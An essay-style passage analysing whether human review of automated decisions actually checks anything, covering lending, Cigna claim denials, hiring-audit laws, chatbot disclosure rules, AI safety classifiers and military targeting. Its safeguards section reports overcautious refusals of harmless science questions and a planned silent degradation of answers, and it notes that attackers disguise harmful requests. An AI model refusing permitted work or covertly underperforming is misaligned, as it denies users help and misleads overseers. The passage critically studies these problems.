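Laboratory experiments can overstate or understate how well loan clerks catch AI errors. Errors are far more common in experiments than at a loan desk. The AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 mammograms, for example. People tend to miss a larger share of errors as errors get rarer, so a clerk whose software is wrong 2 percent of the time might catch a smaller share than the experiments suggest. But a clerk might also catch more, because they can telephone an applicant, may have to answer for the decision, and get to know the software over months. Most of the experiments lasted minutes and used imaginary applicants.

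They are a particularly poor guide to how often a clerk will override the AI. The European professionals barely followed their AI, the Americans followed theirs almost exactly, and the Chinese officers approved a majority of their loans against the AI's advice. Override rates seem to depend on incentives and task design, which differ from bank to bank.

In both hiring experiments, biased advice shifted people's choices toward the bias, whether or not they trusted the AI. This result probably carries over to clerks. A clerk is no better able to see the pattern than the participants were, because she also sees one file at a time and her colleagues decide the others.

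The Chinese lender is the closest match to a real loan desk, but it makes large loans and spends half an hour reviewing each one. The clerk's six-minute review broke even at €400 of harm per error. On the same assumptions, a half-hour review breaks even at €2,000, and a wrongly refused business loan might well do that much harm.

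## Why do organizations keep reviews that check nothing?

A review that checks nothing can still give an organization most of the benefits of a real one. It satisfies auditors, may exempt a decision from a law, and provides someone to blame when things go wrong. Testing whether the reviewer catches errors would cost fairly little money, but the results might be embarrassing, and until recently few courts or regulators asked for such tests. Some now do, and the most detailed attempt is in Colorado, where a company that wants to stay outside the state's law will have to prove that its reviewer did more than look at a score.

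Reviews that check nothing can persist without anyone acting in bad faith. At a bank, a lawyer may ask for human review, a software team may add an "approve" button, and a manager may assign a clerk to press it, each assuming that someone else has made sure the review works. Checking may not be part of anyone's official duties. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) cites a survey of nearly 5,000 workers in which 59 percent of those who used several AI systems said that managing them had become a meaningful part of the job, but only 24 percent said it appeared in their job description or performance goals.

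### Easy to record, awkward to test

The sociologist Lauren Edelman described a similar pattern in American employers' response to civil rights law. Congress banned job discrimination in 1964 without saying what employers had to do to comply. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), she argued that employers filled the gap with visible measures such as equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Some of these changed how employers treated people, but they served as signs of good faith either way.

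In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues analyzed 1,024 federal opinions in job discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly inferred fair treatment from the mere presence of an employer's formal policies and procedures, especially when they had to rule on something they couldn't observe directly.

A reviewer's attention is also hard to observe, and "meaningful" review is a vague standard. If the parallel holds, companies will respond with policies, training certificates and approval logs, and regulators may accept these as proof of meaningful review. But the count covers employment cases, so it supports this prediction only by analogy.

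Auditors may not notice when a review checks nothing. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting professor Michael Power argued that auditors seldom examine the work itself and instead examine the organization's system for controlling it, which encourages organizations to build systems that produce neat records. An auditor at the bank might confirm that the clerk has the right training and has recorded a decision on all 400 files, even if she missed all eight errors.

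The bank could test the reviewer by adding 100 files with known errors to her queue over a few months. At €4 a file, her time would cost €400, though preparing convincing files would cost more. Cost is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. Without the test, the bank can truthfully say that it knows of no problem. If she caught only ten of the errors, it would have a document showing that its safeguard fails, and a regulator or an applicant's lawyer could ask to see it.

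### What a nominal reviewer is worth

Some laws apply only to decisions that software makes alone so, read literally, they no longer cover a decision once an organization adds a person, however little that person does. The best known is Article 22 of the GDPR, which descends from the French law of 1978. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world and found that 20 restricted "solely" automated decisions.

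*Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) quotes European regulators' guidance that a company can't escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", for example by having someone routinely apply the machine's decisions without influencing them. But an applicant sees only a refusal letter, which looks the same whether or not the person behind it read the file.

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues call this skeuomorphic humanity, borrowing a term for designs that imitate an older material or object. They argue that it does harm even if the software's decisions are good. Someone who doesn't know that a machine made a decision loses a real opportunity to contest it. An applicant might, for instance, write a letter appealing to a clerk's judgment when the software made the decision. The public also can't properly debate whether to automate a kind of decision if people still appear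 to be making it.

An organization can also blame the nominal reviewer, as happens to the operator in Elish's moral crumple zone. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) discusses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open. A control panel light showed only that the command to close the valve had been sent, so the operators believed it was shut. Much of the public blame fell on them. Elish notes that an organization may create a crumple zone by accident. A bank's clerk can have her name on every refusal even if the bank didn't hire her as a scapegoat.

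### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

The best-known case of a review that seems to have checked almost nothing is at the American health insurer Cigna. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) describes a system called PxDx, which compared the code for each test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered it necessary and set aside claims that didn't match. A company doctor then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 30,000 hours at six minutes a claim.

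Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple code-matching tool that didn't use AI, and that it sped up payment for common, relatively inexpensive procedures and approved most of the claims it handled. It also said the review came after treatment, so nobody went without care because of it.

This answer is partly reasonable, because if the rule for matching codes is sound, having a doctor read each file adds cost and little else. But in that case Cigna had no medical reason to involve a doctor. ProPublica pointed to state laws and rules under which insurers are expected to make a medical judgment before denying a claim on medical grounds, and a doctor's signature makes it look as if someone has made that judgment. Although the patients had already been treated, a denial could leave them with the bill.

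The company rarely faces consequences for errors in such a system. Cigna estimated internally that 5 percent of patients would appeal denials of one test it considered adding to PxDx. If that rate held for the 300,000 denials, about 285,000 would have gone unappealed, whether or not they were correct. The company would therefore have had little financial reason to improve the review. ProPublica's figures come from a process built for batches, so they don't show that Cigna's doctors became careless as volume grew.

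### Green's case against human oversight policies

Green argues that cases like these follow from the policies themselves. He sorted the 41 documents, which included 23 proposed or enacted laws, by what they ask of the human:

| What the document asks for | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on "solely" automated decisions | 20 | A token reviewer is enough to escape them |
| Human discretion to depart from the software | 14 | People tend to depart from it at the wrong times |
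| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | None defines it precisely, and its usual ingredients seldom help |

The first flaw is that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them. London police officers judged a face recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges override software that advises on pretrial release, they often do so to detain defendants it recommended releasing, and more often when the defendants are Black. Explanations of how software works can lead people to trust it even when it is wrong.

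The second flaw follows from the first, because if people can't correct bad software, promising that they will makes it look safer than it is. Green's main example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because a score that can never change a sentence can't improve sentencing and is therefore useless.

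Officials can then take credit for the software and blame the human. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false face recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigation, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The chief had said the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green thinks the chief and the vendors, who chose to put such a system into use, bear more of the responsibility.

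One reply is that Green's first claim is too broad. Radiologists and the Chinese lender's loan officers did better when they had evidence the software lacked. Green himself cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors. He also cites research in which people did better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the software's advice. His claim is much more accurate for reviewers who have only the information the software had than for reviewers in general.

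Another reply is that weak review may be better than none. In Michigan, fraud accusations were wrong far less often where a person took part, though the two sets of cases may have differed. Green would answer that the agency could also have chosen not to use the software. The second flaw depends on whether human review makes agencies less likely to make that choice, and the evidence for this is thin. Green shows that officials cite human review when they defend a tool, but not that they would have dropped the tool if they couldn't cite it. An agency with no reviewers might have bought the software anyway and cited its accuracy instead.

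The Detroit case also supports Green less clearly than it first seems. A detective who knew that nearly every match was false had an unusually strong reason to check this one. Blaming him would be unfair if, like the operators at Three Mile Island, he lacked time or information, but it isn't obvious that he did. Green accepts that the investigation should have been more thorough. His stronger point, about who chose the system, holds even if the detective was careless.

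Green would require agencies to show publicly that a human check works before they adopt the software. Most laws have instead tried to define more carefully what counts as a real review.

### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, shows how much depends on who applies the definition. An employer that uses an automated tool in hiring must have an independent auditor test it each year for differences by sex and by race or ethnicity, publish a summary, and notify candidates. But the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters give the score the same weight as an interview is outside the law.

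The employer decides for itself whether this describes its hiring, and a candidate can't see the weights. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports, from fewer than 5 percent of the employers, and 13 notices to candidates. Wright and colleagues explain that this doesn't prove the other employers broke the law, because some may not use such tools and others may have concluded that their recruiters have enough discretion. An outsider can't tell these cases from violations.

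City inspectors did little to tell them apart either. According to a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, the city agency reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The agency relied mainly on complaints and received two in two years.

The law relies on employers to know how much weight their recruiters give a score. But people can shift toward advice they rate as poor, as some did in Wilson and colleagues' résumé experiment. An employer could therefore honestly report that the score was a minor factor and be wrong.

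### How courts recognize a token review

Two European rulings meant that companies could no longer decide this question themselves. One concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and it declined to explain in detail, citing trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied a number and that lenders made the decisions.

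In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit bureau makes an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when it produces a score on which the lender "draws strongly". The court reasoned that applicants might otherwise get no explanation, because the lender may not know how the bureau calculated the score and the bureau would not have to tell them. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal.

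This test depends on the pattern across many decisions, so a lender can't avoid it by having a clerk click to confirm each refusal. Override rates are a poor measure of missed errors, but the court was asking how much the score influences lenders, and near-total agreement with the score is decent evidence of strong influence. However, the ruling sets no figure for "strongly", and a lender that refuses 80 percent of people with low scores would be a harder case.

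The other ruling examined the reviewers at Uber, which had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said that specialists on its risk team had reviewed each case. A district court in Amsterdam accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it and described the human involvement as little more than a symbolic act. It held that Uber had not adequately shown what its employees knew or contributed. Uber maintained that the review was meaningful.

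The two courts disagreed mainly over how much Uber had to prove. If a company can just assert that its staff reviewed a case, a driver has almost no way to show otherwise. Requiring evidence from the company puts the burden on the only party that has the records. But the drivers needed a union, lawyers and about two years to get their ruling, so rulings like this will help few of the people affected by token reviews.

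Regulators can look at more cases than courts do. The European Data Protection Board has chosen recruitment for its 2027 coordinated action, a yearly exercise in which national data protection authorities examine the same subject and pool their findings. If they ask employers for evidence of review, the results may give a better idea of how common token reviews are than a few lawsuits can.

### Colorado's presumption

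The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers automated tools that "materially influence" decisions in seven areas, including lending, hiring, insurance and public benefits. An output does so if it is more than a minor factor in the decision and affects the outcome, so the law covers many decisions that a person makes. California's rules take effect on the same day but are narrower. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), they apply only if the business decides without human involvement, and a person counts as involved if they can interpret the output, analyze it with other relevant information, and change the decision.

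Colorado's attorney general adopted rules for the new law in November 2026, but they were not yet final in early December. According to Staney, the rules presume that a score, ranking or recommendation about a person had a material influence if the company reviewed it before or during the decision. The company can rebut this with evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information and had the necessary time, authority and expertise. The AI Act has no such time requirement.

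In one example in the rules, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption still applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it. The law then applies whether or not the company discriminated against anyone, so the company must give rejected applicants an explanation within 30 days and offer them the chance to have a person reconsider.

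The law requires the person doing that second review to be trained, have the authority to change the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, and not "default to the system output". Staney reports that the company must confirm a request within 10 days and finish within 45, and that AI may not assist. The company has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which could excuse a business with many applicants from much of this duty.

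An earlier draft of the rules, from October, presumed that the software's output had influenced a decision when the reviewer had seen that output and reached the same result. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer will often agree with accurate software. If real review doesn't exempt a company from the law, the company has less reason to pay for it.

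The first point is correct, and when a person and the software agree, it is hard to tell who influenced whom. The second is a real drawback, but exempting every reviewed decision would reward token reviews as much as careful ones. The adopted rules are meant to avoid both problems by letting companies present evidence, though whether this works depends on how much the evidence costs.

Suppose an employer uses a score to reject 1,000 applicants. Keeping five minutes of notes on each one, to support a rebuttal, would take about 83 hours. If the employer instead accepts that the law applies, it can send largely automated notices. If 2 percent then ask for a human review and each review takes an hour, the reviews take 20 hours. On these invented but plausible figures, a high-volume employer would stop trying to prove that every decision got a real review and put its effort into the applicants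 who ask.

Review on request might be an improvement. An applicant who asks for a review can supply a fact the software lacked, such as proof that a debt belongs to someone else. Errors are probably more common in the cases people complain about, so the reviewer would see fewer pointless cases. Green objects that review on request comes after the harm and puts the burden on people who may not know they have the right to it. Cigna estimated that one patient in 20 would appeal, so many errors could go unreviewed.

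Enforcement of Colorado's AI law won't soon show whether companies' reviews check anything. In xAI's lawsuit against the state's earlier AI law, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) approved a hold on enforcement in April that also seems to cover the law's replacement. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the state may not investigate or penalize violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block the law. After that, only the attorney general can enforce it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) adds that until 2030, companies get 60 days' notice to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before the attorney general takes action.

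### Whether proof of review becomes paperwork

Edelman's theory predicts that companies will turn the list of acceptable evidence into a form. A recruiter could tick boxes for "considered work samples" and "had sufficient time", and the software could keep each file open for four minutes before allowing a decision. If the attorney general came to accept such forms, completing one would pass for a review even if the recruiter had checked nothing, as clicking the approval button did.

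Some items on the list are especially easy to game. Staney notes that a company can point to decisions that went against the software's output. As a general habit, this rewards overrides whether or not they are right, which is the problem Green found in guidance that treats frequent agreement with the software as a sign of full automation. An employer could ask its recruiters to reject the software's first choice now and then, which would be easy among nearly equal candidates and would correct no errors.

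Reviewers may be unable to answer other items accurately. According to the law-firm blog Byte Back (2026), one of the August proposals considered whether the output had played a "significantly smaller role" than the other information. According to Green, people often don't notice that software has changed how they decide. A recruiter could sincerely certify that the score hardly mattered even though it had determined which files she read closely.

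The notices to applicants could also become formulaic. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) gives an example in which an apartment building tells a tenant that an employee reviews the automated score and the data behind it. That statement would be accurate whether the employee spent 20 minutes or two seconds on the review.

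Still, records can reveal a token review even if they can't prove a careful one. ProPublica could calculate the 1.2 seconds because Cigna had logged its doctors' work. Colorado requires companies to keep compliance records for at least three years, so an employer that claims careful review may have to explain a log showing 200 decisions in an hour. Inventing evidence would also get a company into worse trouble than a weak process would.

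The presumption may change behavior in a more useful way because it applies when someone sees the score. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) listed never having viewed the output as one way to rebut the presumption. An employer might therefore have recruiters judge candidates before seeing any scores. This resembles the preliminary decision that helped in the research Green cites. Hiding the scores wouldn't be enough if the software had already removed half the candidates, because the law counts "constraining" a decision as influence.

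Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed in October 2026, asked for more specific records showing what the reviewer considered. A note that the clerk called the credit bureau and learned that a debt belonged to someone else is much better evidence than a ticked box, because an investigator can check it with the bureau. General notes are weaker evidence than they used to be, because software can now write 1,000 different and plausible explanations in a few minutes. Staney reports a ban on AI assistance for reviews that applicants request, but he mentions none for the records that companies use to rebut the presumption. He also mentions no requirement to test reviewers with planted errors, which would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone.

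## What do oversight rules become when the system is a chatbot?

Chatbots produce far too many messages for anyone to approve each one. Lawmakers have instead required notices that the user is talking to a machine, automatic referrals to crisis services, and yearly reports. The notices probably lose much of their effect with repetition, although the evidence for this comes from other kinds of warnings. Safeguards against catastrophic misuse screen everyone's questions and aren't subject to fatigue, but most of the people they stop are probably innocent.

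If ten million people each got ten chatbot replies a day, reading all 100 million at ten seconds each would take about 278,000 hours, or nearly 35,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Users would have to wait for someone to review each reply, and strangers would read their private conversations. Only the user sees every message, and the user is the person lawmakers want to protect.

### What the laws require

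Twelve American states had passed laws on conversational or "companion" chatbots by September 2026, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). All twelve require operators, the companies that offer the chatbots, to disclose that users are talking to an AI and to have a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm.

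The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), already in force, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, but not bots that only do customer service. Colorado's HB 26-1263, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is broader. The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) describes it as covering publicly accessible AI that "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction". The Colorado Department of Law set out the duties in the August 2026 draft of its rules, though some details may have changed since.

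| Duty | California | Colorado, with the August draft rules |
|---|---|---|
| Telling adults | A notice, if a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human | A notice every day, another every three hours or one always on screen, and an answer whenever they ask |
| Telling minors | A notice, then a reminder every three hours that also suggests a break | A notice always on screen |
| Suicide and self-harm | Referral to a crisis service | Referral, with further steps for repeated or severe signs |
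| Yearly report | Number of referrals, and the protocols | The same, plus total conversations and the share of referrals that were accurate |

California's notice must state that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human". An earlier version of the bill would have sent the three-hour reminder to every user, according to a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly. The final law requires it only for users the operator knows are minors. Colorado's operators, by contrast, must use reasonable methods to estimate each user's age.

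These laws barely mention human reviewers. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require operators to do more when a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis. Colorado's draft suggests that operators describe in their yearly reports whether and when they pass such cases to a person, and any circumstances in which they detect a risk but involve nobody. It does not require them to pass any case to a person. Anyone who does review cases sees only the conversations that software has selected.

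### Do people stop noticing the notices?

An adult in Colorado who talks to a chatbot every day will get at least 365 notices a year. Someone who has used the same companion for months almost certainly knows it is software, so nearly all of these notices will contain nothing new. In that respect they resemble the repeated reminders that doctors in the New York clinics mostly overrode.

People can heed security warnings even when browsers show them on a huge scale, but how often they do varies a great deal from one warning to another. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analyzed more than 25 million warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users. People clicked past about a quarter of Chrome's warnings about malicious websites and a tenth of Firefox's, but 70 percent of Chrome's warnings about problems with a site's encryption.

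Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) looked at repetition more directly in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. They scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes while showing them warnings over a five-day workweek. Attention declined over the week but partly recovered between workdays, and it declined much less when the warnings' appearance changed. In a three-week field experiment with phone apps' permission requests, people also heeded the warnings less over time. The decline was smaller among those whose warnings kept changing.

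If the same holds for chatbots, a daily notice is reasonable because users' attention can recover overnight. For minors, Colorado's draft requires a notice to "remain continuously visible throughout the conversation", in type at least as large as any other text on the interface. A constant notice is probably the easiest kind to ignore. Large type may help at first, but it doesn't make the message new. However, a child who becomes unsure can check the notice at any time.

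Placement matters too. In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Utz, Degeling and colleagues varied the cookie banners shown to more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. Visitors were more likely to interact with a banner in the lower left of the screen. Colorado's draft sets the size of the notice but not its position, and operators have little reason to put it where it interrupts the conversation.

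All of this evidence is indirect. Security warnings concern a danger and usually require a click, and cookie banners require a choice, but a chatbot notice states a fact and requires no response, so people may tune it out even faster. The users lawmakers worry about most, such as a lonely teenager who depends on a companion chatbot, may also respond quite differently from office workers in a brain scanner. That teenager may know the companion is a machine and be attached to it anyway.

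The likely problem with repeated notices is therefore loss of function, but showing this requires a comparison over time. An operator could ask new and long-standing users whether they remember seeing the notice, or compare how many take a break after the first reminder and after the fiftieth. Colorado's draft encourages this sort of testing for voice products, where the department will consider whether the operator checked that users understood they were talking to an AI.

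Wasted time is a smaller concern. A user who sees one two-second notice a day loses about 12 minutes a year. Ten million such users would lose about two million hours, which is a lot of time for a message that people no longer read.

Three-hour reminders may instead appear too seldom. Most conversations are presumably shorter than three hours, and California's law doesn't define a "continuing" interaction, so an operator might restart the clock whenever a user stops for dinner. Colorado's draft closes this gap by counting an interaction as continuous even if the user pauses temporarily or moves to a different thread or chatbot profile. People are probably least likely to ignore a notice that answers their direct question about whether the chatbot is human, because it comes when they want to know.

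### What a count of crisis referrals can show

From July 2027, California will require chatbot operators to report how many times they referred a user to a crisis service. That number is hard to interpret by itself, because it could rise if more users are in danger, if the software has become more sensitive, or if the chatbot has gained users.

Under Colorado's draft, operators would report the total number of conversations and the share of referrals in which the user had actually expressed suicidal thoughts or a risk of self-harm. That share depends heavily on how common real risk is. Suppose that 1,000 of a million conversations involve a real risk, and that the software catches 900 of them but also flags 1 percent of the rest. It makes 10,890 referrals, of which about 8 percent are accurate. A rival operator that refers only the 100 most explicit cases, and is right about 95 of them, can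 report 95 percent accuracy while missing 905 conversations that involve a real risk.

The less accurate system is much better for users. If each of its 9,990 mistaken referrals takes five seconds of someone's time, users lose about 14 hours in total, which is trivial compared with reaching 805 more people at risk. So a low accuracy figure here does not mean the system burdens users too much. Low accuracy could become a problem if users saw the hotline message so often that they stopped reading it. A bigger danger is that operators will make fewer referrals to improve the published figure. The draft partly guards against this by also requiring operators to explain how they find and measure the cases their protocols miss, but it lets them choose the measure.

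Someone at the state must also read the reports critically. In *HB 26-1263*, the legislature's cost analysis of the law, Fung (2026) expects the Department of Law to collect, review and publish them without new staff. The department may demand the underlying records, and operators must provide them within 30 days. Crenshaw reports that the department has promised to focus its early enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". An operator whose protocol looks good on paper but rarely works may therefore go unchallenged for some time, much like the employers whose formal policies satisfied judges.

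### Safeguards that screen everyone's questions

Some chatbot safeguards exist for extreme cases, such as a user who wants help making a biological weapon, but they have to examine ordinary questions to find them. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model based on Claude Mythos, which the company had kept from the public in April because of its hacking ability. Fable 5 came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and outputs involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier is triggered, Fable 5 either refuses or passes the request to a weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8.

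Harmless questions triggered the classifiers from the start. According to *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a journalist at the newsletter Understanding AI asked the model "What is protein?" and was switched to the weaker model. The same question soon got a normal answer. Anthropic reported that fewer than 5 percent of sessions in its early data involved such a switch (*Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity*, 2026), but that figure doesn't separate harmless requests from dangerous ones.

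An average over all sessions also hides how unevenly the burden fell. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. The safeguard blocked a biology student constantly but might never have affected a novelist.

Benchmark results give a better idea of the effect on science questions. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 55.56 percent when refusals counted as failures, which moved it from second place to 94th. If the higher score covers only the questions it answered, the safeguards blocked about 40 percent of the full set. These are exam questions, so nearly all the refusals were unnecessary.

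Being sent to a weaker model is a smaller loss for the user than being refused. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it handled itself, while Opus 4.8 passed 17.6 percent of those the safeguards diverted to it. The combined pass rate was 22.0 percent, so the safeguards diverted roughly 15 percent of the tasks. Some of the gap may reflect harder tasks, but Opus 4.8 passed only 15.8 percent when it attempted the test alone, so the diverted users probably lost something.

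### Why most flagged requests may be innocent

Almost nobody who asks about biology wants to build a weapon, so the base-rate formula gives an unusually high share of false alarms here. Suppose 100 of ten million biology requests are malicious, and a classifier catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the innocent requests. It stops about 100,000 innocent requests, or more than 1,000 for each malicious one it catches.

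Anthropic retrained its biology classifier in August 2026 and reports that this cut biology-related switches by about 85 percent in its tests. In the example, the same reduction in false alarms would still leave about 15,000 innocent requests flagged, or some 160 for each malicious one. Fewer innocent users would be affected, but a flagged user would still be unlikely to be dangerous.

The company also counts only some blocked innocent requests as false positives. Its classifiers are supposed to block "dual-use" work, which could serve good or harmful ends, including virology, toxicology and molecular design. A scientist developing a vaccine may need to grow the pathogen it targets. If the classifier blocks her, it has worked as intended, so her case wouldn't count as an error. As a safety margin, the classifiers also block some requests that are very likely harmless.

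### Whether the price is too high

These findings concern excess cost. Boredom can make the loan clerk less careful, but it doesn't affect a classifier, even after a million harmless questions, so volume alone causes no loss of function. But many mistaken refusals don't prove that the cost is excessive, since the harm prevented could be enormous.

If each mistaken refusal or switch costs a user €1 in time and worse answers, then before the August update the safeguard in the example cost users about €1,050 for each malicious request it stopped. If one malicious request in 10,000 would otherwise lead to an attack that does €1 billion of damage, stopping one is worth €100,000 on average, far more than it costs. These numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on the catch rate. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. If disguise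 let all but one of the 100 malicious requests through, the cost per request stopped would also be about €100,000, and the safeguard would only just break even.

The calculation also assumes that the blocked person can't get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic says its assessments show that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities they couldn't find anywhere else. That is a good reason for a strict safeguard, but it will weaken as other companies' models catch up. Blocking "What is protein?" was unjustified on any assumptions, because the answer is in school textbooks.

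Anthropic defends the broad launch by saying the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it refined the classifiers. For most users, who rarely ask about biology, a model with a crude safeguard was probably better than no model. But the August update shows that more work could have avoided much of the burden at launch. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally responds to harmful and dual-use requests, but its announcement doesn't include a catch rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the looser safeguard also misses more.

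Anthropic had originally planned to give worse answers, without telling the user, to requests about developing rival AI models. After an outcry, it decided within about a day to move these requests to the weaker model visibly instead. It told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The visible version is much easier to correct, because a user who sees that a question about protein has set off a safeguard can complain, while one who gets a worse answer without being told may conclude that the model is bad at the subject.

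Another way to reduce the burden on legitimate users is to check the person instead of each question. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in the field access to several Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. A vaccine researcher proves who she is once, and the stricter classifier can stay in place for everyone else. This makes the identity check more important, since an attacker with convincing credentials would face fewer obstacles than an anonymous student.

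## Do the rules hold up in the extreme cases they were written for?

High stakes have not reliably ensured careful human review in war. An Israeli intelligence officer has described approving targets in about 20 seconds each, an account the army rejects. In 2026 an American strike hit an Iranian school after officials reportedly ignored warnings that their information was old. Some people have done much better. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false. There is much less evidence that weak review in banks and offices contributes to failures in war.

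### Twenty seconds for each name

In *Lavender*, an investigation for +972 Magazine, Abraham (2024) reported the accounts of six intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. The magazine is highly critical of the Israeli army. The officers said that a system called Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, based on characteristics they shared with known members. At its peak, the system marked about 37,000 people.

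In earlier wars, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer had to cross-check the evidence that a man was a senior commander, find out where he lived and learn when he was there. This was possible because the list contained only a few dozen names. After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, the army decided to target the group's members regardless of rank. Analysts checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's names and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. According to Abraham's sources, the army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the evidence behind each name.

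One senior officer, identified as B., said he spent 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He checked that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women fighters and a woman on the list was probably a mistake. He said he added nothing except a stamp of approval, although a separate estimate of civilian deaths still followed.

Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, or roughly a week's work for five people. If the sample's error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of those people did not belong to Hamas, and the check could catch only the women among them. A man who had been given a Hamas member's old phone would pass, and B. said such mistakes happened often. The error rate may also have risen at times, because the army accepted lower ratings on days when it ran short of targets.

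This was a loss of function, but boredom or fatigue can't have been the main cause. The officers described a decision to stop checking. Reviewers didn't have to ask whether the man belonged to Hamas, so an alert reviewer would have caught hardly more errors than a tired one.

Another officer defended that decision, saying it was worth spending time on a senior commander but not on a junior militant. This is an excess-cost argument, and it fails at the army's own error rate. Suppose an hour of an analyst's time per name costs €40 and catches half of the errors. With one name in ten wrong, the hour pays for itself if the average error does €800 of harm, and bombing the wrong man in his home does vastly more. The argument could work only if delay also did great harm, for example by leaving real fighters free to attack. Two of Abraham's sources also said the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths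 for each junior militant. The amount of checking seems to have depended on how much the target mattered to the army, and very little on the harm a mistake would do to the people in the house.

The Israeli military (IDF) disputes most of this. In a statement updated in October 2026, it says it is "completely false" that such tools select targets by themselves (IDF, 2024). Its procedures require a trained analyst to identify each target, an authorized intelligence officer to approve it, and a commander to assess the expected civilian harm before deciding on the strike. The IDF describes Lavender as a database that organizes existing intelligence and says nobody may rely on it alone. In a reply to The Guardian, it also denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

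That last denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture that Abraham obtained footage of, in which the head of the army's data science and AI center described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. The rest of the two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the army describes its rules and the officers describe what they did. A rule requiring independent examination can be in force while an officer spends only 20 seconds on the examination. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army doesn't appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale.

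The 20-second figure still rests on one anonymous officer's memory. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders can't fully judge such reports unless the army opens its systems to them. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the army's digital tools use faulty data and inexact approximations, which would make a real check more valuable.

### The school in Minab

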